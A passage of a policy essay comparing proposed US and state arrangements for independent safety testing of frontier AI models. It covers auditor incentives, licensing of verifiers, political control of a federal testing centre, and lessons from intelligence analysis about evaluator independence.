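| H.R. 9363 (bill) | Nobody, since the centre's own staff do the testing | Congress | Government officials, and the public if they allow it | The centre's leaders would still answer to the Commerce Department |

The accord, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all let the company choose and pay its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The accord relies most heavily on the board committee, but it is uncertain how firmly a board can resist pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over a personal scandal, and that the board said it did not intend to bring him back. The board reinstated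 him within days, after Trump and his vice president pressed the directors. The dispute did not concern safety testing, but Nvidia's directors would also sit on the committee that oversees its auditors.

An auditor who checks compliance, as in Illinois, may have little to say about whether a company's verdicts are right, because a company could follow lax rules perfectly. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a developer's framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. That question is more useful, but answering it takes more judgement, which leaves more room for preference.

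The threat of losing a licence could make verifiers stricter with the companies that pay them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, welcomes the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves unreliable. But the threat would also give verifiers a reason to please the Commerce Department, whose secretary has promised American dominance in AI. Few companies would need a licensed verifier, since the requirement would apply only to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each verifier might therefore depend on a handful of clients, as the credit rating agencies did before 2008.

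H.R. 9363 passed the House Science Committee unanimously in June. It would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said even that was too little and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer argues that a legal basis would help protect the centre from political influence, because a hostile administration could not easily abolish it.

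A legal basis would have done little to prevent the events of 2026, though, because the White House reportedly tightened its control of the centre without abolishing it. Under the House Science Committee's text, the commerce secretary would establish the centre through an under secretary, which would leave it under political control. To prevent a repeat, Congress would need to add something like a fixed term for the director, a duty to publish, or a requirement to tell Congress when someone overrules the staff.

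None of this is imminent. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that no bill from the package had reached the House floor, and any that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse. Lau and colleagues write that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, is reworking the bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so a tougher state audit law could stay in force.

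### Close enough to be heard

Most of these safeguards are meant to distance evaluators from the people who want a particular answer. Intelligence officers have argued for more than 70 years about how much distance is desirable. In Curlee's summary of the debate, Sherman Kent, the founder of modern American intelligence analysis, thought analysts had to keep away from policymakers to stay objective. Gates later warned that policymakers wouldn't read analysis that didn't address the questions they faced.

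In June 2026, officials seem to have paid little attention to the American testing centre's tests of Anthropic's models. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because Commerce's main task is to promote economic growth. The centre would then face the new department's preferences instead. The Pentagon, for example, wanted Anthropic to loosen its safeguards, so an evaluator inside the War Department could face pressure to call looser safeguards adequate.

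Distance from leaders also offers less protection than Kent's argument suggests, since closeness to leaders was a poor guide to pressure in Rovner's cases. Evaluators need distance from leaders' power over their jobs and wording, but they can still talk to leaders about which decisions are coming and which risks to test. An embedded evaluator has both the distance and the contact if the terms are good, since they work close to the evidence and the staff but have an employer elsewhere.

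Congress could give a distant evaluator influence by requiring officials to obtain its written assessment before restricting or approving a model, and to answer it in writing if they disagree. Officials could still accept the risk. A binding veto would give the evaluator more influence, but it would also give everyone affected a stronger reason to try to distort its findings. The written answer could become a formality, but the process would still leave a dated record of what the evaluators concluded before the decision.
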